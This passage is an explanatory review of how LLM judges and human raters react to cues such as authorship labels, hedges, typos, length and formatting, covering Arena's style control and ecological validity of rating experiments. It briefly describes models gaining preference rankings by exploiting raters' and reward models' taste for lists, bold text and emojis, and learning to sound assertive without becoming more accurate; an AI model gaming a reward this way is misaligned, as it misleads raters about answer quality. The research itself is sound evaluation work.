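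People and models also made different mistakes. People were too generous to hasty generalisations, which draw a broad conclusion from a few cases, while the models were too generous to arguments that something is good because it is natural or traditional. People and model judges could therefore each catch some errors that the other misses.

### Why the results differ

Both experiments on authorship labels included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judges. The human label raised these models' trust in health answers but didn't change their ratings of an argument's logic. Since the models were the same, the difference probably comes from the task. Who wrote an answer is relevant to how much to trust it, but not to how logical its argument is. Nahar and colleagues also suggest that the effect of a label depends on the task.

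The task can explain much of the difference between the human results too. Sun and colleagues' participants had no medical training and read each answer once, so a label was one of the few clues they had. Xu and colleagues' students could see that two answers were identical, and many of the questions were easy to check, such as where a man was if he was lying on moss and looking up at trees. So people can ignore notes when they compare identical texts and still rely on labels when they judge health advice.

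The model judges never saw the original next to the copy with the note. If they had, they might have called the two equal as well. A fair test would show people and models one version at a time and ask both about quality and trust. It would then show the two versions together to another group of people and another group of models. If the note lowered people's ratings by 0.2 points in the first setting and a model's by 1.5, that would be much better evidence that the model overreacts.

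### Hedges when the right answer is available

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) describes a test in which GPT-4o added phrases such as "I'm not sure" or "very confidently" to 2,000 answers to factual questions. Each model judge saw the question, a reference answer and the edited answer, and decided whether the edited answer was correct. Because the judges had the reference answer, they didn't need to consider how sure the edited answer sounded.

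The small model Llama 3 8B accepted 95.0% of GPT-4's correct answers when they had no added phrase, 90.1% when they sounded confident and only 47.8% when they were hedged. Hedging also raised its rejection rate for wrong answers from 46.8% to 87.2%. The model became more likely to reject any answer, right or wrong, and its d′, which measures how well it told the two apart, fell from about 1.6 to 1.1.

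According to the researchers, human judges decided by correctness and weren't swayed by the phrases. Kim and colleagues and Steyvers and colleagues found that hedges lowered people's belief in an answer, but their participants had no reference answer, so the hedge was useful information. The models differed from people here because they still reacted to the hedge when it was no longer useful.

A model judge could read some of the hedges, such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer", as refusals to answer, although the human judges apparently didn't. When the researchers added hedges to a stronger model's answers, more than 30% of the model judges' preferences switched to a weaker model.

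### Tests with no people in them

Many tests of model judges don't include human ratings. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) introduced CALM, an automated framework that changes answers or the information around them and measures whether a judge's verdict changes. The changes include the order and length of answers, majority opinions, cited authorities, emotional tone and logical fallacies. This can show that a judge is unstable, but not whether people are more stable, because no people rate the same material.

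KC's BabelJudge has the same limit. It damages good answers with simple programs and counts the original as correct. In its published test, a compressed version of the small model Qwen2.5-7B compared ten reference answers in each of four languages with damaged copies. The copies had five kinds of damage at two levels of severity, and the model judged each pair in both orders, for a total of 200 judgments per language.

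| Language | Chose the original | Same verdict in both orders | Chose the padded answer | Reliability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 81.5% | 63% | 7.5% | 0.700 |
| Hindi | 83.5% | 67% | 25% | 0.714 |
| Arabic | 77.0% | 64% | 17.5% | 0.695 |
| Swahili | 66.0% | 48% | 17.5% | 0.550 |

The reliability score combines accuracy with consistency across orders, then subtracts penalties for position bias and for choosing padded answers:

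(0.6 × accuracy + 0.4 × consistency) × (1 − 0.8 × position bias) × padding penalty

KC argues that accuracy alone understates the gap between Hindi and Swahili. The table doesn't support this, because the two languages differ by 17.5 points in accuracy and about 16 points in reliability. The padding penalty changed none of these scores, because it applies only when a judge chooses the padded answer more than half the time. The difference in padding between English and Hindi is only 3 versus 10 out of 40 judgments, based on ten reference answers per language.

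The Swahili result is more convincing and should worry anyone who wants to use this judge in that language. But without Swahili-speaking raters, it doesn't show how the judge compares with people, some of whom might also choose a padded answer.

Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, studied how spelling and punctuation affect judgments of social bias. They asked a model questions that invite a stereotype, such as which of two employees lacked stamina, and four judges decided whether each response picked one person, the other or neither. The researchers altered 3,822 responses by adding typos, using informal spelling or removing punctuation, and counted how often the judges changed their verdicts.

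With typos in up to three words out of ten, Llama 3.1 8B changed 10.7% of its verdicts. Some switched from one person to the other, while 240 changed from "neither" to a person and only 2 from a person to "neither". Ryu and colleagues suggest that a judge has to understand the whole response to see that it takes no side, but can pick a person from a fragment. When they combined the kinds of noise, the imbalance appeared in 41 of the 42 questions behind the responses, so it doesn't come from a few odd questions.

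Ryu and colleagues did not ask people to judge the noisy responses. A person would probably recognise "Hwoever, we do konw" without trouble, but might misread a badly garbled name. In Wu and Aji's experiment, crowd raters hardly penalised bad English, while GPT-4 penalised it heavily. The comparison is rough, because Wu and Aji measured how much judges liked the answers and Ryu and colleagues measured whether judges understood them.

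### Have newer models closed the gap?

Larger or newer judges are usually steadier when the researchers change only the surface of an answer.

| Change | Small or older judge | Larger or newer judge |
|---|---|---|
| Unfavourable notes and rewrites | Llama 3.1 8B: −0.85 points | GPT-4.1: −0.36 points |
| Hedges on correct answers | Llama 3 8B: accepted 47 points fewer | Llama 3 70B: accepted 3 points fewer |
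| Typos | Llama 3.1 8B: 10.7% of verdicts changed | GPT-5.4: 1.7%, Gemma 4 12B: 1.2% |

Xu and colleagues write that the effect of their changes didn't track model size, but in their results the three judges with 8 to 14 billion parameters had the three largest drops. Gemma 4 has only 12 billion parameters and was the steadiest judge in Ryu and colleagues' experiment, so size isn't the only factor. Gemma 4 came out in June 2026, almost two years after Llama 3.1.

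The typos may not have caused GPT-5.4's few changes. The model switched 30 verdicts from "neither" to a person and 24 the other way, which is roughly what random inconsistency would produce. The researchers removed randomness from the three open models' verdicts but don't say they did so for GPT-5.4.

Authorship labels are an exception to this trend because they still affected GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 when the question was about trust. In Sun and colleagues' analysis of attention, the extra weight on the human label was even greater in the larger models of a family.

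Asking a judge to reason step by step doesn't seem to help much. Xu and colleagues found the same asymmetry between favourable and unfavourable changes with and without this instruction, and Nahar and colleagues found that it made no real difference to their results. Models trained to reason at length may behave differently, but Ryu and colleagues switched that mode off in the two judges that offered it. None of these experiments compared the same judge with human raters both with and without reasoning, so we don't yet know whether reasoning brings judges closer to people.

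Making a model judge more robust to a property brings it closer to people only when people ignore that property too, as they did with hedges when a reference answer was shown. If people respond to the property, more robustness moves the model away from them. On Nahar and colleagues' comments, for example, a model that ignored authorship was further from people than one swayed by it would have been.

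### Why people and models might respond differently

Preference labels could explain part of the difference, because ordinary data are confounded. Answers with jargon won slightly more often in the training data, although people disliked jargon in Bharadwaj and colleagues' edited pairs. A reward model trained on that data cannot learn that readers would prefer the same answer in plain words.

Training can also exaggerate a preference that people really have. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a list to the same content in prose. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the list's score should be higher by

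ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41

If people pick the list in 60% of pairs and nothing else differs, a reward model that has learned this preference perfectly will always score the list higher, so it picks the list in 100% of pairs. Part of the gap between human and model skew rates can therefore arise even when the model has learned the preference exactly. Comparing the human percentages with the probabilities implied by the model's scores would avoid this problem.

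Sun and colleagues cautiously suggest that models may have learned from human preferences to favour human authors, but their experiment can't confirm this. To test it, researchers would have to compare the same model before and after training on preference labels. Models might also have learned this preference from ordinary text, where people often say they distrust AI.

Models may also apply their standards more consistently than people do. *A closer look at how large language models trust humans* (2025) compared how models and people decide whom to trust, for example with a loan or babysitting. Both responded to competence and integrity in mostly the same direction, but the models' judgments were more extreme and more consistent. People tended to merge the separate traits into a general impression of a good person, which resembles the halo effect.

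GPT-4 may have penalised planted errors so much more than the crowd because it checked consistently, while the crowd may not have read closely. Consistent checking doesn't explain why Llama 3 8B rejected correct answers for containing a hedge, or why typos changed its successor's verdicts, since a judge can also apply a bad rule consistently.

Fatigue affects people but not models. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) argues that people checking a model's labels start agreeing with them without much thought when they get tired. If fatigue caused the difference between people and models, the gap should be small at the beginning of a session and grow as people tire. Nahar and colleagues found no effect of presentation order in a session of about 26 minutes, which counts against fatigue in their case. People in the groups whose label put a human first finished about three minutes sooner than the others.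 The label may have reassured them, so that they read less carefully from the beginning.

### Replacing raters and predicting them

A developer who wants to know which answers are correct should compare the judge's verdicts with answers whose correctness is already established; the judge doesn't need to resemble people. Tests like BabelJudge are useful for this as long as the damage makes the answers worse. The developer should also hide anything that could sway the judge without bearing on correctness, such as authors' names, AI labels and earlier reviews. Sun and colleagues recommend this kind of blind judging. For user-written text, it makes sense to check that correcting the spelling doesn't change the judge's verdict.

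A model judge can't predict what people will prefer without some human ratings. A developer who relied only on the models in Nahar and colleagues' experiment would have concluded that authorship labels don't affect judgments of logic, and would have missed an effect of almost one point on a 5-point scale in people's ratings.

A small human sample can correct a model's estimate. Suppose a model judge compares 1,000 pairs and picks the list 85% of the time. People and the model then both judge another 150 pairs. The model picks the list in 84% of these pairs, and people pick it in 66%. The model overstates the preference by 18 points, so the corrected estimate is 85 − 18 = 67%.

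How much this helps depends on whether the model and people agree about individual pairs. At best, they disagree only on the 18% of pairs that produce the gap. The standard error of the corrected estimate is then

√(0.85 × 0.15/1000 + 0.18 × 0.82/150) ≈ 0.033

With the 150 human judgments alone, the standard error would be about 0.039. Adding the model's verdicts reduces it about as much as 50 more human judgments would, and a million more model verdicts would barely reduce it further. If the model's choices are unrelated to people's from pair to pair, the standard error rises to about 0.050, and the developer would do better to discard the model's verdicts.

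The correction also applies only to the property the developer tested. The same small judge overvalued a claim of careful editing and marked answers down for good reviews, so a correction that works for lists could worsen predictions about flattery.

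## Do the results hold for ordinary rating work?

Human ratings from an experiment are a good standard for a model judge only if raters behave the same way in their ordinary work. Contracted staff rate answers for a developer, often for months, while crowd raters do short tasks on an open platform and visitors to public leaderboards vote on answers to their own questions. An experiment can resemble one of these kinds of rating and differ greatly from the others.

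### How the experiments differ from the job

Edited pairs draw attention to whatever the researcher changed. In ordinary rating work, the answers usually differ in many ways at once, and formatting is only one of them. That may be why Bharadwaj and colleagues found a much stronger preference for structure in edited pairs than in ordinary training data.

Planted errors can be odder than real ones. Models do invent facts, but they rarely make errors as strange as recommending yoga with a flute. Odd errors should be easier to spot, so an experiment that uses them would make raters look more careful than they are. Planted errors can also be too hard to spot, which would make raters look careless. The bugs that OpenAI's contractors planted in code, for example, were generally harder for people to find than ChatGPT's own.

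The questions in these experiments are mostly easy and general, which is fairly realistic for everyday chat. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard built into a chat app, which sometimes asks users to compare their current model's answer with another model's. Most of the prompts needed no more than a high school or undergraduate education. The language models that Scale AI used to classify the prompts labeled 12.4% as coding and 4.0% as reasoning tasks. Developers pay experts to rate much harder material, so results from easy questions are weaker evidence about those ratings.

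The choice of raters matters more. Wu and Aji's experts, for example, penalised major errors far more heavily than their crowd raters did. There seem to be no experiments that show the same edited pairs to both crowd raters and a developer's own staff.

Experiments with short sessions are a good match for leaderboard rating. About 60% of Scale AI's users made three comparisons or fewer, and users with under 20 comparisons accounted for 95.3% of the total. Contracted staff may make that many in a morning. Nahar and colleagues found no effect of order within 26 minutes, but that doesn't show whether order matters in the sixth hour of a shift.

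Finally, leaderboard users ask the questions themselves, which probably changes how they react to flattery, and they may already be attached to a model. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* gives some evidence of such attachment. Since March 2026, Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) has turned 10% of its one-to-one chats into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. Models from the same company as the earlier replies in the chat had an advantage. The user may already have liked that company's style, or the new answer may have fitted better with the conversation so far.

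### Two meanings of "ecological validity"

Researchers use the term ecological validity for how far a result holds in the setting it is meant to describe. The psychologist Egon Brunswik used it more narrowly, for the correlation between a cue and the thing it indicates in a person's natural environment. In the 1950s, he and a colleague measured photographs and found that lines that are close together tend to belong to the same object, though the correlation was weak.

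Brunswik's "ecological validity" is what earlier sections called cue validity, a property of the environment that doesn't depend on how people use the cue. He used a different term, "representative design", for sampling the situations in an experiment from those people actually face.

Whether an experiment is realistic and whether the feature it tests indicates accuracy are separate questions. A test of citations on a live leaderboard would be very realistic even if citations had no connection with accuracy, and a laboratory test might be artificial even if citations were an excellent guide to accuracy outside the laboratory.

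### When is it a mistake to trust a cue?

Suppose half of a model's answers are assertive and half are cautious. 70% of the assertive answers and 50% of the cautious ones are correct, so 60% are correct overall. Assertive answers then make up 0.35/0.60 = 58.3% of the correct answers and 0.15/0.40 = 37.5% of the wrong ones. Before reading anything, a rater should put the odds that an answer is correct at 60 to 40, or 1.5. Bayes' theorem updates these odds after the rater notices an assertive tone:

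1.5 × (0.583 / 0.375) ≈ 2.33

If a rater who can't check the facts sees one assertive and one cautious answer, and exactly one of them is correct, the assertive one is correct 70% of the time (odds of 2.33). Assertiveness is therefore a cue worth using, even though its correlation with correctness, which Brunswik called ecological validity, is only about 0.20.

If the developer then trains the model on these choices, the model learns to sound assertive without learning any new facts. When three quarters of the formerly cautious answers have become assertive, only about 61% of assertive answers are correct. When all of them have become assertive, the figure is 60%. Every answer, correct or wrong, is then assertive, so the ratio in the formula is 1 and tone carries no information. A rater who still expects 70% of assertive answers to be correct overestimates their accuracy by 10 points.

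Each rater chose sensibly at the time, so the fault lies in using those choices as a training target. *From Lists to Emojis* describes the same risk for formatting. It reports that models can raise their preference rankings by exploiting raters' and reward models' preference for lists, bold text and emojis, and that adding less than 1% biased data can noticeably bias the result.

Trusting a cue is also a mistake when the rater could easily check what the cue is supposed to indicate. Hedging, for example, shouldn't matter to a rater who has the reference answer. And the cue has to be valid for the answers being rated. Confidently worded answers were correct more often than hedged ones when Zhou and colleagues let models choose their own wording, but seemed to contain more errors when Hosking and colleagues told models which tone to use. A rater who learned to trust confidence from the first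 set of answers would misjudge the second.

### What real votes show about length and formatting

Results from natural data and edited pairs differ most on length. In Scale AI's votes, an answer 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. But Bharadwaj and colleagues' raters chose the longer version in about a third of the rewritten pairs.

Both results can be right, because a naturally longer answer often covers more of the question, and padding doesn't add coverage. The rewritten pairs are better evidence for a developer deciding whether to tell a model to write more, while the votes are better evidence for predicting which of two existing models will win votes.

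Chatbot Arena's researchers used a regression to try to separate the effect of style from the quality of the content. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, started from the Bradley–Terry model and added terms for style. In August 2024, LMSYS (2024), the research group behind the site, published the method as "style control". The probability that model A's answer beats model B's becomes

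1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B) + γ × z)))

where r is a model's strength, z measures how the two answers differ in style, and γ is how much voters seem to reward that difference. For length,

z = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Dividing the difference in length by the combined length makes it proportional. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens give z = 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens give 0.33, although both pairs differ by 20 tokens. The regression has similar terms for the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages, each with its own γ.

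Suppose models A and B are equally good, but A's answers are usually three times as long, so z is 0.5. If γ is 1, A wins 62% of those votes, and the ordinary Bradley–Terry model would put A about 87 Elo points ahead. With style control, the regression can use the votes in which A's answer was no longer than B's. A wins only half of those, so the regression attributes the lead to length and gives the models equal strength.

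In 2024, controlling for style changed the rankings quite a lot. GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose. On a subset of hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place with the latest ChatGPT model, and Llama 3.1 405B came third. Of the style features, length had by far the largest effect.

The adjustment mattered for later models too. In an early-2025 copy of the leaderboard on Hugging Face, a preview of Grok-3 is joint first on the ordinary ranking and third with style control. That year, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to emojis and to how positive an answer sounds. Arena was still publishing a style-controlled text ranking in mid-2026, when andreferretti pointed out in *Text style control is out of sync* that Gemini 3.5 Flash was missing from the published data, and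 a staff member added it by hand.

Arena now uses the same kind of correction for effects other than style. It has counted votes from converted chats since May 2026. For these votes, the regression includes one term for voters' tendency to favour the left-hand answer and another for the advantage of models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies.

### Why the regression cannot prove cause

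Li and colleagues warn that their analysis is observational, so an apparent effect of length could be due to quality. For example, showing the reasoning makes an answer both longer and better. Arena also warns that its analysis of sentiment is observational.

Suppose voters care only about correctness. On half the questions, model A shows its working, writes three times as much as B, gets more right and wins 70% of the votes. On the other half, the two models write equally long answers and each wins 50%. The regression fits these votes perfectly with equal strengths for A and B and γ = 1.7. Its users would wrongly conclude that voters prefer longer answers and that A is no better than B.

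This might matter for real models. In Scale AI's version of style control, adjusting for length moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth. The adjustment was fair if the extra length was padding, but unfair if it was useful detail. Formatting is a slightly clearer case. OpenAI's o3, which Scale AI had noticed often returned plain text, rose from ninth to fifth after an adjustment for Markdown, the code that produces headings and bullet points.

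Scale AI also found that users preferred answers that took longer to load. The company suggests that people may read a delay as a sign of careful thought, but slow models may also be better in ways that the regression doesn't measure. An experiment could test this by delaying a random half of the answers for a few seconds and leaving their text unchanged. Li and colleagues said they hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting for the same reason.

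### Do people in experiments behave as they do elsewhere?

Social scientists have compared survey experiments with real behaviour, and their results are mixed.

The best-known success comes from Switzerland, where until 2003 some towns decided by secret ballot whether individual immigrants should become citizens. Voters received a leaflet describing each applicant. In *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015) recruited 1,979 citizens of those towns in 2014 and showed them invented applicants with the same kinds of detail, such as age, education and country of origin. They then compared the effect of each detail with its effect in the old votes.

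In the real votes, applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia were 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rejected than similar Dutch applicants. The survey matched the votes most closely when people saw two applicants side by side in a table and accepted or rejected each one. Across 21 effects, the average error was 2 percentage points. Most of the effects were close to zero, which makes a small average error easier to achieve, but this design also reproduced the large penalty for Turkish and Yugoslav applicants almost exactly.

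The design that described a single applicant in a short paragraph looked much more like the real leaflet, but it missed the penalty almost completely. Hainmueller and colleagues think people paid less attention to this format. Of the people who saw it, 72% accepted every applicant, compared with 56% in the side-by-side group. So showing raters one answer at a time doesn't necessarily make an experiment more realistic, even though chatbot users read answers that way.

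The results also depended on who took part. When the researchers gave one of the paired designs to students and staff at a Zurich university, the average error was 7 points and the largest was 28. This group didn't penalise Turkish or Yugoslavian applicants at all. A developer who wants to know how its lawyers will rate contracts should probably run the experiment with lawyers.

Even the best design predicted the overall rejection rate badly, implying that voters would reject 21% of the applicants when they had rejected 37%. By analogy, an experiment may correctly find that a list raises ratings by 0.3 points without accurately predicting the average rating.

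Forster and Neugebauer (2024), in *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior*, found a much worse match between survey answers and real behavior. They sent 3,002 fictitious applications to German firms advertising apprenticeships. Eight weeks later, they asked the same firms to judge nearly identical applicants in a survey, and 480 did. A Turkish name lowered the chance of an invitation by 7 percentage points in real hiring but made no difference in the survey. Shame might explain that, but the survey results were also wrong about college dropouts, a less sensitive subject. In the survey, recruiters were 5 points less likely to invite dropouts than people who had never gone to college. In real hiring, dropouts had done 2.8 points better, though the difference was not significant.

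The gap remained when Forster and Neugebauer kept only the firms that took part in both halves, but this check is weak. With 480 firms, the standard error of a difference in real invitation rates is about 4.6 points, so an effect of 7 points could easily go undetected.

Rating experiments have an advantage over both of these studies because a rater who picks the better answer is doing what the researcher wants to study, whereas the recruiters were predicting what they would do. An invitation also takes a firm's time and money, but raters give up nothing by preferring one answer to another, in an experiment or in ordinary work. The German result is a more relevant warning for experiments that ask people to predict whether they would use a chatbot again or follow its advice.

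### Do raters guess what the researcher wants?

People in experiments may guess the hypothesis and try to confirm it, which psychologists call a demand effect. To test for this, Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five political science experiments with over 12,000 people and told a random subset what the researchers expected to find. On average, this didn't change the results. Even paying people to confirm the hypothesis had no detectable effect when the experiments were pooled, though it did in some of them.

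de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, deliberately pushed people's beliefs about the researchers' aims in 11 standard economic tasks. Their bounds on the effect averaged 0.13 standard deviations. If a shift of that size applied to a rater's leaning between two answers, it would turn an even split into roughly 55 to 45. That could create a weak preference out of nothing, but it couldn't produce the 90% preference for structured answers in Bharadwaj and colleagues' edited pairs.

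There are two reasons for caution. First, people may fail to help the researcher because they aren't reading carefully, a possibility discussed in *Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019). Second, Mummolo and Peterson partly explain their result by pointing out that people in survey experiments usually see only one version, so they can't easily tell what varies. This explanation doesn't apply when raters see both versions side by side.

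Ordinary rating work has demand effects too. Contracted raters follow guidelines and know that someone may review their choices, so they have reason to guess what the developer wants. An experiment that removes all such pressure may therefore be less realistic.

### What if the rater had no settled view?

So far, this section has considered how well experiments measure raters' preferences, which assumes that raters have them. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters often don't. They cite decades of survey research showing that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and often form a preference on the spot from whatever seems important at that moment.

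The researchers looked for raters who had scored the same answer more than once. In PRISM, one person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. The researchers examined 44 cases in which a rater's scores for an identical answer differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They classified 57% as "non-attitudes", where the rater had no real preference, and 32% as preferences constructed on the spot. In one example of a constructed preference, a rater scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then at 54. The answer could seem balanced or evasive, depending on the rater's frame of mind.

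They also used PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a request is. When two requests had the same meaning but different wording, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One rater scored a request to override a nuclear reactor's controls 100 and a reworded version 0.

If this reading is right, a preference found in a perturbation experiment may not be one that most raters hold. Suppose 65% of raters choose a list over the same content in prose. Most raters may lean slightly towards lists. Or 70% may have firm views and split evenly, while the other 30% don't care and choose the list because it looks tidier, which also gives 35 + 30 = 65%. In the second case, the preference might vanish if raters were asked "Which would you rather read?" instead of "Which is better?", and a developer would be wrong to treat it as something users want. Offering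 a "no preference" option would help to tell the cases apart, because in the second case 35% would choose the list, 35% the prose and 30% neither.

One good objection to this argument is that an inconsistent rater may still have a weak preference. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if someone picks A over B in 75% of contexts, training on that preference can be reasonable. They also accept that many comparisons, especially those with a clear difference in quality, involve stable preferences. But they object to treating every label as if it came from a stable preference.

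Another objection is that errors cancel out over many ratings, or that a better statistical model could absorb them. The researchers reply that the errors lean in one direction. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower than the other half, and removing inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. But the scale could produce this pattern. Someone who rates every dangerous request 100 is perfectly consistent and has a high average, while someone who uses the whole scale has a lower average and more room to be inconsistent. The changed verdicts also don't show that the remaining raters were right, and the researchers say it's an open question whether removing people improves a reward model.

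A simpler explanation is that raters weren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues say the inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks, which weakens this explanation but doesn't rule it out, since a rater can pass a check and stop paying attention later. Context could also explain the inconsistencies. PRISM's raters scored an opening answer alongside other models' answers to the same prompt, so the same plain greeting could deserve different scores depending on the other answers.

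It's also unclear how common the problem is. The 57% describes ratings that the researchers had selected for being unstable. They sorted these partly by content, so an unstable rating of a greeting counted as a non-attitude almost by definition. They report that scores differed by at least 15 points in about 20% of PRISM's similar pairs, but also that the average gap was 23.7 points. For both to be true, the inconsistent pairs would have to differ by an average of at least 58 points, but the 44 that they examined closely differed by 35.

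The argument is most convincing for questions about values and for answers that give a rater almost nothing to judge, and less convincing for inserted errors that a rater has noticed.

### How to make an experiment more realistic

Most changes that bring an experiment closer to ordinary work give up some control over what differs between the answers or who rates them.

| Change to the design | What becomes more realistic | What it costs |
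|---|---|---|
| Compare each version with an unrelated answer | Nothing points to the edited property | Roughly four times as many judgments |
| Correct errors that models really made, instead of planting new ones | The errors themselves | Someone has to find them first, so the hardest ones never enter the experiment |
| Put test pairs into contracted raters' normal queue | The raters, guidelines, pace and fatigue | The result may apply only to one developer's guidelines |
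| Let people ask their own questions | Their interest in the answer | Edits must be automatic, and no two people rate the same text |
| Change the formatting of random answers on a live leaderboard | Almost everything | It only works for properties that a program can change, and some visitors get a worse answer |
| Show some pairs again weeks later | Nothing, but it shows how settled the ratings are | Extra ratings that add no new prompts |

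The first drawback is that raters have to make more judgments. Suppose 62% of raters would choose the list over the prose if they saw the two side by side. About 136 judgments are enough to detect that preference with 80% power. If raters instead compare each version with an unrelated answer of similar quality, then under the Bradley–Terry model the list wins about 56% of the time and the prose 44%. Detecting this gap takes about 530 judgments, because the researcher has to estimate two percentages instead of one.

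The live test probably gives a leaderboard the most useful evidence for the effort. A short program could remove the headings and bold type from one randomly chosen answer in each comparison. Because the choice is random, better models couldn't be the reason if formatted answers won more often. Even a slight preference would soon show up, since one model on the early-2025 leaderboard had over 200,000 votes.

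For other properties, a developer could start with tightly controlled pairs, which are cheap, and then retest any property with a large effect in its raters' normal queue. If raters choose lists 90% of the time in the controlled pairs and 60% of the time in the normal queue, the developer should use the 60% to predict its own labels.
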